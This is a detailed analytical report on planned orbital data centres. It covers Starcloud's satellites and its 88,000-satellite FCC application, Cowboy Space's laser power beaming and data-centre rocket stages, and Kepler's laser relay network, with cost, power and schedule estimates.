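The Next Web listed several GPUs, including one from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came between the H100 and Rubin. The satellite will also have storage that keeps its contents when the power is off, so customers can leave data on board and come back to it.

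Starcloud-2 will also carry one Outposts server blade from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. Outposts is hardware that AWS normally installs in a customer's own building, where it runs the same services as an AWS data centre. A customer who already uses AWS could, in principle, move software to the satellite without rewriting it.

Starcloud also plans to fly a bitcoin-mining computer. Mining chips make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds a valid answer. The work suits a satellite in some ways, because it needs very little communication, it can stop whenever another customer wants the power, and a radiation error usually wastes only one guess. But it earns very little per kilowatt, so on a satellite this size it is better understood as a trial than as a source of income.

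The satellite sheds its heat through a radiator that launches folded and opens in orbit. Starcloud calls it the largest commercial deployable radiator ever sent to space. The International Space Station's radiators are much larger, but they are not commercial. An 8 kW load needs roughly 10 to 20 square metres of radiator under good conditions. The radiator may be the most useful test on the flight, because Starcloud's larger designs depend on radiators that unfold reliably and work for years.

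### Who would use it

Starcloud names Crusoe, an American company that builds and runs AI data centres, as an early customer. The two companies announced in October 2025 that Crusoe would run its cloud service on a Starcloud satellite due for launch in late 2026 and offer limited GPU capacity from orbit by early 2027. The first Starcloud-2 is now due in January at the earliest, which leaves Crusoe little time to meet that date.

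Johnston told SpaceNews that there was also demand from the US Department of Defense and Earth-observation companies. For users on Earth, Starcloud has advertised secure backup and "premium sovereign cloud computing, fully independent of Earth". Full independence is doubtful, because under the Outer Space Treaty a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it, and customers on the ground still need a ground station or another company's network to reach their files.

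Johnston expects Starcloud-2 to be the company's first satellite to earn more than it costs to design, build and launch. He says this is because hosted payloads, equipment that other organisations pay to put on the satellite, "cover the whole cost of the development". Selling space on a satellite is an established business, so if most of the money comes from hosted payloads, a profit on Starcloud-2 would be little evidence that customers will pay orbital prices for computing.

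### Funding and Nvidia's investment

Starcloud raised $170 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, led the first part of the round and co-led the second with EQT, a private equity group that owns more than 70 data centres. On 21 August, Manhattan West, an investment firm, led a further $250 million round at a valuation of $2.3 billion. This brought the total Starcloud had raised since 2024 to $450 million. BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026) linked interest in such companies to SpaceX's stock market listing.

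Nvidia first invested in Starcloud in August. The companies did not disclose the amount. Nvidia's known support before then came through Inception, its programme for start-ups, which gave Starcloud technical help and access to GPUs. Some outlets were already calling Starcloud "Nvidia-backed" at that stage.

The investment makes Nvidia a part-owner of Starcloud as well as its supplier, and Nvidia was promoting the company before it invested. In its article about Starcloud, Nvidia repeats the founders' forecasts on cost and energy without questioning them. But Nvidia also had reason to look closely at the flight data, because it wants to sell chips for orbit. Johnston said Nvidia invested when it did "because of all of this data that we got from Starcloud One".

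Starcloud plans to spend the August money on manufacturing, engineering work with Nvidia and future launches. Dina points out that the company cannot yet book many of those launches.

### Starcloud-3 and the plan to fly Space-1

Starcloud wants to mass-produce its Starcloud-3 satellite, which should weigh about 3 tonnes and supply 200 kW. Johnston described it to SpaceNews as "solar panels, radiators, chips and two optical terminals". The terminals would connect by laser to other companies' broadband satellites, which would carry customers' data to and from the ground. Customers could install their own computers on board, as they do when they rent space in a data centre.

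| Satellite | Mass | Power | Watts per kg | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | 60 kg | About 80 W, from the stated ratio | 1.3 | Launched November 2025 |
| Starcloud-2 | 450 kg | 8 kW | 18 | Two booked for 2027 |
| Starcloud-3 | About 3 t | 200 kW | 67 | In development |
| Starcloud-4 | Not published | 5 GW | Unknown | Concept |

Starcloud-3 would have to produce almost four times as much power per kilogram as Starcloud-2, which has yet to fly. The radiator in Turyshev's worked example sheds 100 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, Starcloud-3 would need 2 tonnes of radiator, leaving only one tonne of its 3-tonne target for the chips, the structure and nearly 700 square metres of solar panels. If the radiator used the advanced carbon-fibre panels that Forethought considers possible, it would weigh between 0.6 and 1.2 tonnes, and the target would be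 more believable. Starcloud has not published a breakdown of the mass.

By March the company had welded the first chassis. It is setting up production lines in a building in Woodinville, near Redmond. SpaceNews reported the building's size as 3,000 square metres in March, but in August the company said it was 100,000 square feet, or about 9,300 square metres.

Johnston expects about 50 of the satellites to fit on one Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX is developing, and hopes to begin launching them in the middle or second half of 2028. He assumed that SpaceX would start launching its own larger Starlink satellites on Starship by early 2027 and take other companies' payloads 18 to 24 months later. On that schedule, the first flight could easily slip into 2029. SpaceX is also a competitor. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*, it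 plans to start mass-producing its AI1 satellite, which has a similar computing capacity to Starcloud-3, as soon as the end of 2027.

Starcloud plans to use its future satellites as an early flight platform for Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. The August announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), describes the collaboration "as announced in March 2026", but Nvidia's March release did not connect Starcloud with Space-1.

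Payload reported that Starcloud hoped to fly Space-1 in late 2028 and that Nvidia still had to build it. Johnston's engineers were working out where to put shielding, how to protect the hardware from launch vibration, and how hot the chips could run. The plan has been in doubt since Kyber Galaxy replaced Space-1 on Nvidia's product page. If Nvidia has dropped Space-1, Starcloud will need another chip, perhaps the small version of Kyber Galaxy, and may have to redesign the cooling around it.

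Starcloud has also arranged a smaller mission to lunar orbit. *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026) reports that Firefly Aerospace is due to carry a prototype Starcloud data centre there in 2028 on its Elytra spacecraft. The payload, SC-1, is separate hardware from Starcloud-1, despite the similar name. The case for processing data on board is stronger near the Moon than in low Earth orbit, because the link to Earth is about 380,000 km long.

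### The application for 88,000 satellites

On 13 March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve the use of radio frequencies on US-licensed satellites, accepted for filing Starcloud's application to operate up to 88,000 satellites. This means only that the application is complete enough for the agency to consider and for the public to comment on. Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) shortened this to say that the FCC "accepted the scheme", which sounds like approval.

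The satellites would occupy shells up to 50 km thick at altitudes between 600 and 850 km. All would follow dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbits, where Starcloud expects "near-continuous power generation". Seasonal eclipses would interrupt generation for up to about 16 minutes per orbit at 850 km and slightly longer at 600 km.

Starcloud asks for relatively little radio spectrum because its customers' data would travel by laser to broadband networks such as SpaceX's Starlink. It wants part of the Ka band, a range of high radio frequencies, only for tracking and controlling its satellites. It offers to use the band on a non-interference basis, meaning it must not disturb other users and cannot demand protection from their interference. The arrangement avoids a contest over crowded frequencies but makes Starcloud dependent on networks owned by SpaceX, Amazon and Blue Origin, which all have data-centre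 interests of their own.

Starcloud's figure of 20 GW for the whole constellation is consistent with the planned 88,000 satellites. At Starcloud-3's 200 kW each, they would total 17.6 GW, and reaching 20 GW would take an average of 227 kW. Nearly every satellite would therefore have to be a Starcloud-3 or something slightly more powerful. The two Starcloud-2 satellites booked for 2027 total 16 kW, less than a millionth of the goal.

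Starlink, the largest constellation in service, had about 10,000 satellites when Starcloud applied. FCC rules normally require an operator to launch half of its satellites within six years and the rest within another three. Starcloud would have to launch about 20 satellites a day to meet the first deadline. Cowboy Space has asked the FCC to waive this requirement for its own constellation. ISS Tracker's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* describes its waiver requests as similar to those of Starcloud, SpaceX and Blue Origin.

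The American Astronomical Society filed comments on Starcloud's application on 13 April, according to AAS (2026). Satellites in these orbits are almost always in sunlight and pass over places where it is dawn or dusk, so they would be visible during the hours when astronomers look for asteroids close to the Sun. Starcloud had promised in its application to work with astronomers and use "established brightness mitigation measures", but operators developed most of those measures on much smaller satellites.

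Debris is another concern. Starcloud says it will coordinate with other operators and check each new satellite in a lower orbit first, so that one with an early fault falls back to Earth quickly. The check is a good precaution against early faults, but it does not help if a satellite fails after reaching 850 km, where it can stay for a century or more. If 1% of the constellation failed that way, there would be 880 large objects that nobody could steer.

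The company also says the satellites will burn up completely on re-entry, which would protect people on the ground but leave the material in the upper atmosphere. If each satellite weighs 3 tonnes and lasts five years, the lifetime Google and Turyshev use, about 48 would re-enter every day, with a combined mass of around 145 tonnes. By comparison, NASA estimates that 44 tonnes of meteoritic material reach the Earth daily. Scientists are still studying how metals from burning satellites affect the ozone layer.

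The application was reportedly still pending in August, and no decision had been reported by early December. The FCC can approve part of a request, as it did in 2022 when it allowed SpaceX to launch 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites it had asked for. A similar decision would still allow Starcloud far more satellites than it can launch this decade.

### The 5 GW design

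Before Starcloud applied for a constellation of 88,000 medium-sized satellites, it was known for its design for a single enormous one. Nvidia's article describes this design as a 5 GW orbital data centre with solar and cooling panels about 4 km long and 4 km wide. Starcloud's website still lists it as Starcloud-4. Four of these data centres would match the 20 GW planned for the whole constellation.

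The stated size is about right for the solar panels. A square 4 km on a side covers 16 million square metres and receives 21.8 GW of sunlight. Cells that are 22% efficient would turn this into 4.8 GW of electricity, or about 5 GW.

The 4.8 GW is the output of new panels, before any losses. If pumps and power conversion need a quarter as much power as the chips, as in Turyshev's example, that output supports only 3.8 GW of computing. Turyshev allows 5,640 square metres of panel per megawatt of computing, which accounts for ageing. At that rate, 5 GW of computing would require a square of panels 5.3 km on a side. He allows 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt, so the radiator would cover 12.5 square kilometres, which fits within a square of the stated size.

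Deutscher gives the solar array's area as 2.5 square miles, but an array that size would produce only about 1.9 GW. Since 4 km is 2.5 miles, 2.5 miles is probably the length of one side, and the area should be about 6.2 square miles.

The geometry is therefore plausible, but the mass is much less so. At 100 watts per kilogram, the radiator for 5 GW would weigh 50,000 tonnes, more than 100 times as much as the International Space Station. Deutscher describes a cylinder joined to the solar array, with container-shaped modules of liquid-cooled servers attached. Robots or astronauts would have to assemble it from parts carried up on a very large number of launches, and coolant would have to flow across kilometres of structure. The 88,000-satellite plan avoids this assembly because each Starcloud-3 launches complete. However, it gives up the fast cable connections that a single structure could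 offer a customer training one large model.

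## Cowboy Space, formerly Aetherflux: a rocket stage that becomes a data centre

Baiju Bhatt, who co-founded the share-trading app Robinhood, started Aetherflux in 2024 to collect solar power in orbit and send it to the ground by laser. The company became Cowboy Space in May 2026 and now plans to use most of that power in orbit, in data centres that are also the upper stages of its own rocket. By early December 2026 it had launched one satellite, Reason-1, to test the original idea.

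### Sending power to the ground by laser

Most earlier designs for solar power from space were for structures kilometres wide that would beam power down as microwaves from geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Bhatt told SpaceNews in October 2024 that nobody had built one because engineers could not develop it in steps: "It's all or nothing." He proposed small satellites in low Earth orbit instead, each beaming power to a ground station as it passed, then handing over to the next. About 100 would serve military bases and remote mines, where fuel is expensive and sometimes dangerous to deliver.

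The hardware can be small because infrared light has a much shorter wavelength than microwaves and so spreads less. The width of the spot on the ground is roughly:

d = 2.44 λR/D

Here λ is the wavelength, R the distance and D the width of the transmitter. Undecided's *Why Space-Based Solar Isn't Entirely Stupid* calculates that a telescope 13 cm wide produces a spot 10 m across at a wavelength of one micrometre and a distance of 550 km. A transmitter using 12 cm microwaves would have to be about 16 km wide to do the same.

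The drawback is the energy lost on the way. Solar panels turn sunlight into electricity, a laser turns that into infrared light, and solar cells on the ground turn it back into electricity. *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (Turyshev, 2025) gives an efficiency range for each step of a similar system at the Moon. The last column applies those ranges to 100 kW of sunlight.

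| Step | Share that gets through | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 20–35% | 20–35 kW |
| Laser | 30–50% | 6–18 kW |
| Pointing | 70–95% | 4–17 kW |
| Optical path | 80–99% | 3–16 kW |
| Receiver | 20–60% | 0.7–10 kW |

Between 3% and 28% of the electricity from the panels therefore comes out of the receiver. The result would be worse through the Earth's atmosphere, because air scatters some of the light and thick cloud blocks it. Henri Barde, a retired power engineer at the European Space Agency, told Undecided that a satellite would have to put about 5 kW into its laser for every kilowatt delivered, an efficiency of about 20%.

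Ground tests have done less well than that. In May 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, delivered more than 800 watts over 8.6 km for 30 seconds, a record for both power and distance (DARPA, 2025). At shorter distances its receiver turned just over 20% of the laser light into electricity. *Wireless Energy Transfer for Space Applications* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites another test in which 1,035 watts of laser light yielded about 152 watts at 1 km, or 15%. At these rates, a system with a 40% efficient laser would deliver 6 to 8% of the original electricity. An orbital system could do better, because DARPA's team built its receiver in about three months without trying to maximise efficiency, and its beam crossed the densest part of the atmosphere. But Lin and colleagues caution that ground tests do not validate the whole chain from orbit.

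A satellite also has to hit its target while moving at more than 7 km a second. Barde estimates that it must point to within about one microradian, or 55 cm on the ground from 550 km up. Satellites with communication lasers already achieve this, but with much weaker beams.

Each pass over a ground station lasts about ten minutes. Payload's *Robinhood Cofounder Reveals New Space Solar Power Start-Up* reported that Aetherflux planned for its first satellite to transmit for only 30 to 60 seconds per pass, and identified heat from the laser as the main technical difficulty. A 1 kW laser firing for a minute sends down about 17 watt-hours of light. At DARPA's 20% conversion efficiency, the receiver would turn that into about 3 watt-hours of electricity, about a fifth of a phone charge.

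The same beam spread over a 10 m spot would deliver about 13 watts per square metre, just over 1% of full sunlight. Ordinary solar panels covering that spot would produce about 16 kW at noon. A commercial satellite would need a far more powerful laser, and the power it delivered would still be most valuable at night, when solar panels on the ground produce nothing.

### The move to computing

A computer on the satellite can use the panels' output directly. On Turyshev's figures, it would have 3.5 to 30 times as much power as a ground receiver supplied by the same panels. Bhatt made this argument in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Baiju Bhatt left Robinhood to build a space-based solar power grid* (2026), and by then he regarded orbital data centres as the company's main long-term market. The satellite still has to send the results down, but a communication laser needs far less power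 than the chips.

The dawn-dusk orbit is the best for computing but poor for delivering power. A satellite in this orbit passes over most places only around sunrise and sunset, so it could not supply a base at midnight, except near the poles. A language model's user does not need the satellite overhead, because other satellites can relay the data.

On 9 December 2025 Aetherflux announced Galactic Brain, a group of computing satellites, with the first due in early 2027. On 11 May 2026 it changed its name to Cowboy Space Corporation and announced that it had raised $275 million at a $2 billion valuation, in a round led by Index Ventures, an early-stage investor. According to SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets with orbital data center upper stages*, this brought total funding to about $365 million, and the company had yet to launch anything.

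Bhatt told SpaceNews that power beaming was now "a building block" and that the long-term business was computing in orbit. In Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M*, he said most of the company's work would shift to computing and a new rocket. His case to investors rests on the shortage of electricity on Earth. *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers on brand-new rocket* (Howell, 2026) reports the company's claim that a new data centre in a major US market can wait five to seven years or more for a grid connection. This delay helps Cowboy only if it can build and launch its satellites sooner.

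The planned constellation, Stampede, would have up to 20,000 satellites of about 1 MW each. It would total up to 20 GW, the same as Starcloud's, with fewer than a quarter as many satellites. Cowboy applied to the FCC in May. On 28 August the agency's Space Bureau sent a deficiency letter asking for missing details, including the satellites' dimensions, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron* (2026). Cowboy has asked the FCC to waive the deployment deadlines, arguing that it could start commercial service with a single satellite. As of late October the FCC had not approved the plan.

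### What the combined design saves

A rocket's first stage drops away partway through the climb, and the upper stage carries the satellite to orbit and releases it. The launch company then discards the upper stage, after spending fuel to lift several tonnes of tanks and structure into orbit. Cowboy wants to keep the upper stage and build the data centre into it.

*Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) describes a rocket stage in which three parts would each do two jobs. The stainless-steel skin would become a radiator, the ammonia propellant would become the coolant, and the nitrogen that pressurises the stage would also unfold the solar wings. Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating officer, told Woodburn that with a separate satellite "you're paying for that same metal twice". The design also omits much of a satellite's frame and the adapter that holds a satellite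 on its rocket.

The possible mass saving is large. A 1 MW radiator that sheds 100 watts per kilogram, the figure used in Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers*, would weigh 10 tonnes, and the rocket should be able to carry a little over 15 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit.

However, the skin can replace only part of that radiator. If the upper stage is 5 m wide and 30 m long, a generous guess for a rocket that has to travel by road, its sides cover about 470 of the 2,500 square metres that Turyshev's example needs. The skin would then save about 2 tonnes of radiator. To shed 1 MW on its own, it would have to run at about 180°C, far too hot for the chips. Even the skin of the entire rocket, including the first stage, would cover only about 1,350 square metres. The stage will almost certainly need extra radiators that unfold, and the value of the combined design will depend heavily on their mass.

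The planned size leaves room for them. Each satellite would unfold to 132 by 73 m, a rectangle of about 9,600 square metres, which is more than the 5,640 square metres of solar panels in Turyshev's example.

### What the stage has to do in orbit

An upper stage normally works for a few hours at most, but Cowboy's would have to work for years. On its first day, it would have to shut down its engine, make its tanks safe so that leftover propellant cannot burst them, and unfold wings longer than a football pitch. It would then have to keep those wings pointed at the Sun and its lasers pointed at other satellites or at the ground.

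The computers launch attached to the stage that carries the engine, so they need protection from its vibration. In orbit, pumps have to move ammonia past most of the stage's skin, because stainless steel conducts heat only about a tenth as well as aluminium. The cooling system also has to avoid leaking despite years of impacts from small debris. The International Space Station has used ammonia cooling for decades, but astronauts have had to go outside to deal with leaks.

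Combining the two vehicles also makes each depend on the other. Starcloud can move a finished satellite to a different rocket if its first choice is late. Cowboy can't, because its data centre is part of the rocket's upper stage, and a launch failure would destroy both. In 2024 Bhatt objected that nobody could develop giant solar power stations in steps, and the same objection applies to some extent to his new design. Cowboy can test chips, lasers and cooling loops on small satellites first, but it can't test the complete vehicle until the rocket flies.

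Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* calls the plan coherent but extraordinarily difficult, because the company is taking on rocket engines, launch operations, cooling, radiation protection and laser communication all at once. It expects the first customers to want inference, sensor data analysis or defence work rather than training for large models.

### Why Cowboy wants its own rocket

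Besides the combined design, Bhatt's reasons are dedicated access to space and control over cost. He told Payload that a company planning to build at scale has to "invest in and own" its launches. Starcloud, by contrast, is waiting for a competitor's rocket, Starship.

The argument became stronger during 2026 as other launches grew scarce. Foust (2026) reports in *Rolling their own* that satellite operators increasingly expect SpaceX to use Starship mainly for its own missions. He also thinks that Cowboy and AST SpaceMobile, a satellite phone company that announced its own rocket in November, may be underestimating how hard it is to build a rocket.

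Cowboy also plans to sell launches through a programme called Big Iron Express. Customers could fly equipment that needs up to 1 MW of power. The programme could bring in money before Stampede is large enough to do so, but Yaffe said government customers "want to see a completed rocket" first.

### Reason-1

Reason-1 launched on 1 October 2026 on Transporter-18, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rideshare. Aetherflux had planned the mission for late 2025 or early 2026, and in January 2026 Bhatt still expected to launch two demonstration satellites that summer.

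The satellite is meant to send power from low Earth orbit to a receiver on the ground with an infrared laser. It uses a standard spacecraft made by Apex. Cowboy built the payload, which Freethink's *The billionaire building space lasers to power Earth* described in 2025 as a laser, a telescope, a pointing mechanism and other optics. The US Department of Defense contributed an undisclosed amount to the work. Early descriptions called the laser "kilowatt-class", and Undecided later reported a peak of up to 4 kW. Bhatt said in May that the company was still settling the details.

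Reason-1 is not an orbital data centre, and Cowboy has not announced any Nvidia hardware on board, so the launch does not show that the company has started using Nvidia's chips in space.

In late October Yaffe told Woodburn that tests since launch had raised "zero red flags" and that the first attempt to beam power would probably come within a few weeks. No report of an attempt or a result had appeared by early December. A delay of a few weeks is common for a new satellite, and a laser test also needs clear sky above the receiver, so the lack of a report is little evidence of either success or failure.

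Researchers at the California Institute of Technology already sent power from orbit to Earth in 2023, using microwaves, though only enough arrived to be detected. The important figure from Reason-1 will be the receiver's electrical output compared with the power going into the laser. Detecting the beam would be an achievement because it would show that the pointing works, but Cowboy would still have to show that the power is useful. Even a very good result would settle little about the data centres, because the business now depends on using power in orbit.

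### Big Iron

Cowboy presented its rocket, Big Iron, in Palo Alto on 26 October 2026. It would stand 86 m tall, compared with 70 m for Falcon 9 and more than 120 m for Starship. Nine engines, which Cowboy calls Clydesdales, would power the first stage, burning methane and liquid oxygen. Each should produce 300,000 pounds of thrust, giving the rocket over one and a half times the thrust of a Falcon 9 at lift-off. The first stage is supposed to land and be reused.

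In May the company was aiming for a payload of 20 to 25 tonnes, but the October figure is "15,000+ kg". The design may have shrunk, or the earlier figure may have been for an orbit that takes less fuel to reach than a sun-synchronous one. SpaceNews did not say which orbit the figure was for. If 15 tonnes is the mass of the whole data centre, the data centre would supply about 67 watts per kilogram, the same as Starcloud's target for Starcloud-3.

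Every Stampede satellite needs its own launch, so the full constellation would take 20,000 launches. If the satellites last five years, Cowboy would have to launch about 11 a day to replace those that wear out. SpaceX launched about 165 Falcon 9s in all of 2025. Cowboy talks of flying several times a day, from sites with about four launch pads each.

The company has set the first flight for December 2028, about two and a half years after it announced the rocket. Other large rockets have usually taken longer.

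| Rocket | Announced | First flight planned | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | September 2005 | 2007 | June 2010 |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance) | April 2015 | 2019 | January 2024 |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | September 2016 | By 2020 | January 2025 |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace) | November 2023 | 2025 | December 2025 |
| Big Iron (Cowboy Space) | May 2026 | December 2028 | – |

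At Falcon 9's pace, Big Iron would fly in early 2031. At New Glenn's, it would fly in the second half of 2034.

The Chinese rocket Zhuque-3 is the best evidence that Cowboy's schedule is possible. Like Big Iron, it is made of stainless steel, burns methane and has nine first-stage engines, and it reached orbit about two years after it was announced. But its maker, LandSpace, had already flown an earlier methane rocket with engines of the same family. Cowboy still has to develop a new methane engine, and the wait for one delayed both Vulcan and New Glenn.

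In October Cowboy tested part of the Clydesdale's combustion chamber at NASA's Stennis Space Center. A team of about 30 had built and tested the part in 90 days, and Yaffe said the company was almost a year ahead of schedule. But a complete engine also needs high-speed pumps to force propellant into the chamber, and these are often harder to develop. After that, Cowboy has to run nine engines together and build an upper stage unlike any that has flown.

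Money may be the bigger problem. AST SpaceMobile, which also hopes to start launching in 2028, is using Firefly Aerospace's engines instead of developing its own. Foust reports that it will pay Firefly $1.3 billion for a licence to make the engines, a set of engines for the first three rockets, and engineering help. Cowboy has raised less than a third of that for its engine, rocket, launch sites and data centres combined. It will have to raise much more before its first flight, which looks unlikely to happen in 2028.

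### Nvidia and the computing satellite planned for 2027

In May 2026 Cowboy said it was working with Nvidia to put Space-1 Vera Rubin Modules into low Earth orbit (Chowdhry, *Cowboy Space Corporation Raises $275 Million Series B At $2 Billion Valuation*). SpaceNews reported that the modules would fly on the first Galactic Brain satellite early in 2027. Neither company has announced an order or a delivery date.

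By October, Cowboy was describing its plan differently. It still expects to launch a computing satellite in 2027, but Woodburn's report no longer specifies early in the year or names the Nvidia product. The company's next satellite is now Reason-2, which will run GPUs for commercial and government customers and process weather data in orbit for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Reason-2 is probably the Galactic Brain mission under a new name, although Howell's May article described the 2027 mission as a cluster of satellites testing laser communication.

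Cowboy may not be able to get a Space-1, which disappeared from Nvidia's product page in December. A small satellite can use an existing chip instead, since Starcloud flew an H100, which Nvidia designed for use on the ground.

For Big Iron, Cowboy now specifies five racks of Vera Rubin GPUs per stage. If these are standard 72-GPU racks, each stage would carry 360 GPUs, less than half of the nearly 800 that Data Center Frontier reported in May. Each rack would have about 200 kW available. Cowboy has not said that it will use Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia presented five weeks after Cowboy announced the five racks. It would be an obvious choice, since it fits 72 GPUs into about half a tonne, and five of them would use about a sixth of the rocket's 15-tonne payload.

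## Kepler Communications and Axiom Space: computers on a laser-linked network

Kepler Communications, founded in Toronto in 2015, runs a satellite network that carries other satellites' data by laser. Its ten newest satellites contain 40 of Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules. Axiom Space, an American company known mainly for the commercial space station it plans to build, owns two computers aboard those satellites and has another on the International Space Station. Kepler and Axiom mainly want to process data that is already in orbit, unlike Starcloud and Cowboy Space.

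### How a relay works

Satellites in low orbit can use the downlink only 30% of the time "at best", Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, told Payload. With a relay, the data takes a different route:

1. The customer's satellite points its optical terminal, a small telescope with a laser, at a Kepler satellite, and the two terminals lock on to each other.
2. The customer's satellite sends its data at up to 2.5 gigabits a second.
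3. The Kepler satellite forwards the data by laser from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches one with a ground station in view. The satellites use the Internet Protocol, so the network can choose another route if a link drops.
4. The last satellite sends the data to the ground, and Kepler passes it on to the customer.

The link speed comes from Kepler Communications' *Kepler Connect* (2026), a sales brochure. Terminals from different manufacturers can communicate if they follow a standard set by the Space Development Agency, which buys satellites for the US military. Each Kepler satellite has at least four terminals, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces Launch Date for First Tranche of Optical Satellites* (2025). That is enough to link to the satellites ahead and behind while serving a customer and a ground station.

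BetaKit's *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online* (2026) reports that Mitry has compared the pointing to holding a laser on a baseball 6,500 km away while moving at 7.5 km a second. A baseball is about the size of the receiving telescope, which is 80 mm wide on a standard terminal. The aim can be much looser than the comparison suggests because the beam spreads. By the formula used above for Aetherflux's power beam, an 80 mm telescope at the usual wavelength of 1.55 micrometres makes a spot about 300 m wide at that distance. The receiver catches less than a millionth of the light, which is plenty for data but too little for transmitting power, so a power beam needs different equipment.

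Kepler Communications promises a delay of under 750 milliseconds between satellite and ground in *Kepler Hosted* (2025), a brochure for customers who want to put their own equipment on its satellites. Light takes only about 70 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth in low orbit, so most of the allowance must be for the equipment that handles the data along the way.

The laser link between satellite and ground may be the weakest, because thick cloud blocks it. Kepler has made laser links with more than ten ground stations on several continents, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations* (2026), so the network can use a station with a clear sky if one is available. Fewer stations are available at any one moment, because the Earth turns beneath the satellites and they are in view of each station for only part of the day.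 If three stations were in view and each was independently cloudy half the time, all three would be cloudy an eighth of the time. Kepler also offers radio links for some services.

### How much time a relay saves

Suppose a satellite takes 50 GB of images just after it moves out of range of its ground station. It circles the Earth every 95 minutes, and its radio sends 800 megabits a second. In the first column of the table, the satellite makes one ten-minute pass over a station per orbit. In the second, it makes three evenly spaced passes, which add up to Mitry's 30%. The third column uses Kepler's advertised speed and 95% availability.

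| | One pass per lap | In view 30% of the time | Kepler relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait before sending | 85 min | 22 min | None, if a link is ready |
| Time to send 50 GB | 8 min 20 s | 8 min 20 s | 2 min 40 s |
| Last image arrives after | 93 min | 31 min | Under 3 min |
| Most data in a day | 0.9 TB | 2.6 TB | 26 TB |

Most of the time saved comes from not having to wait for a ground station. Even at the radio's speed, a relay would deliver all the images in under nine minutes. An operator with many ground stations already waits less, so it gains less from a relay than an operator with one station, and might not need a relay unless the images are urgent.

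The daily volume is consistent with Kepler's figure of more than 20 TB a day for equipment on its satellites, which connects at a slightly lower 2.2 gigabits a second. A customer could transfer that much only by using a link almost all day without sharing it.

The delay of less than a second applies once the satellites are connected. An operator who decides on the spot to send an image may wait several minutes first. According to Kepler Communications' *Unlock The Possibilities With The Kepler Network*, customers can reserve guaranteed contacts up to ten minutes before they start or ask for the next available contact. They must request a continuous connection at least 30 days ahead.

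The other condition is coverage. Kepler advertises 95% availability anywhere in low Earth orbit above 400 km, but the brochure describes two rings of satellites nearly at right angles. According to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces On-Orbit Compute Capacity on Optical Data Relay Network* (2025), the first group would have nine satellites and a spare in sun-synchronous orbit, and a second group would bring full coverage. Only the first group is in orbit.

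The Earth blocks much of the view from a single ring. If the ring is at about 550 km, a customer's spacecraft at the same height whose path crosses the ring at right angles has a Kepler satellite in view for a little under half of each orbit. A spacecraft whose path lies close to the ring always has one in view. The 95% figure probably describes the network expected after the second group launches in 2028.

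### What the service costs

Kepler charges by the gigabyte, and the price depends on how long the customer can wait. These are its 2026 prices for early customers:

| Maximum delay | Price per GB | Cost of 50 GB |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 hour | $1.50 | $75 |
| Under 1 hour | $4 | $200 |
| Under 30 minutes | $6 | $300 |
| Under 15 minutes | $8 | $400 |
| Live | $10 | $500 |

The smallest commitment is $150,000, which the customer must use within 18 months of the start of its mission. At the live price this buys 15 TB, or about 13 hours at full speed. Most customers will probably pay to send only their urgent data this way and hold the rest until their spacecraft can send it to a ground station.

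The customer's satellite also has to carry a terminal. The standard model weighs 15 kg and draws 70 watts, equal to a quarter of Starcloud-1's mass and nearly all of its estimated 80 watts of power. Kepler also lists smaller terminals that weigh 3 kg and draw 40 watts. A large imaging satellite can carry either without much trouble, but on a very small one, a terminal leaves less mass and power for the camera.

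### The ten satellites in orbit

Kepler launched its laser test satellites in November 2023 and in June 2024 confirmed that they could link to each other. Kepler Communications' *Expanding the Boundaries of Connectivity* describes a link to the ground in May 2025, made with the company Cailabs, and a two-way link with an aircraft that September, made with the Space Development Agency and General Atomics. The aircraft link matters to military customers because it could get data to a crew without going through a ground station.

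The first working group launched on 11 January 2026, slightly later than planned (late 2025). The ten satellites shared a Falcon 9 with 30 other payloads, according to Machi's *SpaceX Rideshare Launches Kepler’s Initial Data Relay Sats*. Each weighs about 300 kg, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Successfully Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* (2026), and some carry Earth-observation equipment for customers. For such customers, the hosting brochure lists a payload limit of about 120 kg, at least 400 watts of power, 8 TB of storage and a satellite designed to last five years.

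Kepler's laser relay network consists of the ten satellites launched in January, though some coverage makes it seem larger. BetaKit's *Kepler’s $430-million USD Series D launches Canadian space tech* (2026) puts the number of Kepler satellites in orbit at 33. Kepler gives 33 as the number it has launched to date, including earlier satellites built for other purposes.

Kepler was already calling the network commercially operational in March, but it announced commercial service only on 24 August, as the first group completed its checks. Airbus has sold laser relay through European satellites in geostationary orbit since 2016, so Kepler went too far in August when it called its service the first commercial space data relay available. Kepler has a better case for being first with an independent laser relay in low orbit. Mitry names SpaceX as the only other company that can provide real-time access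 to data from space.

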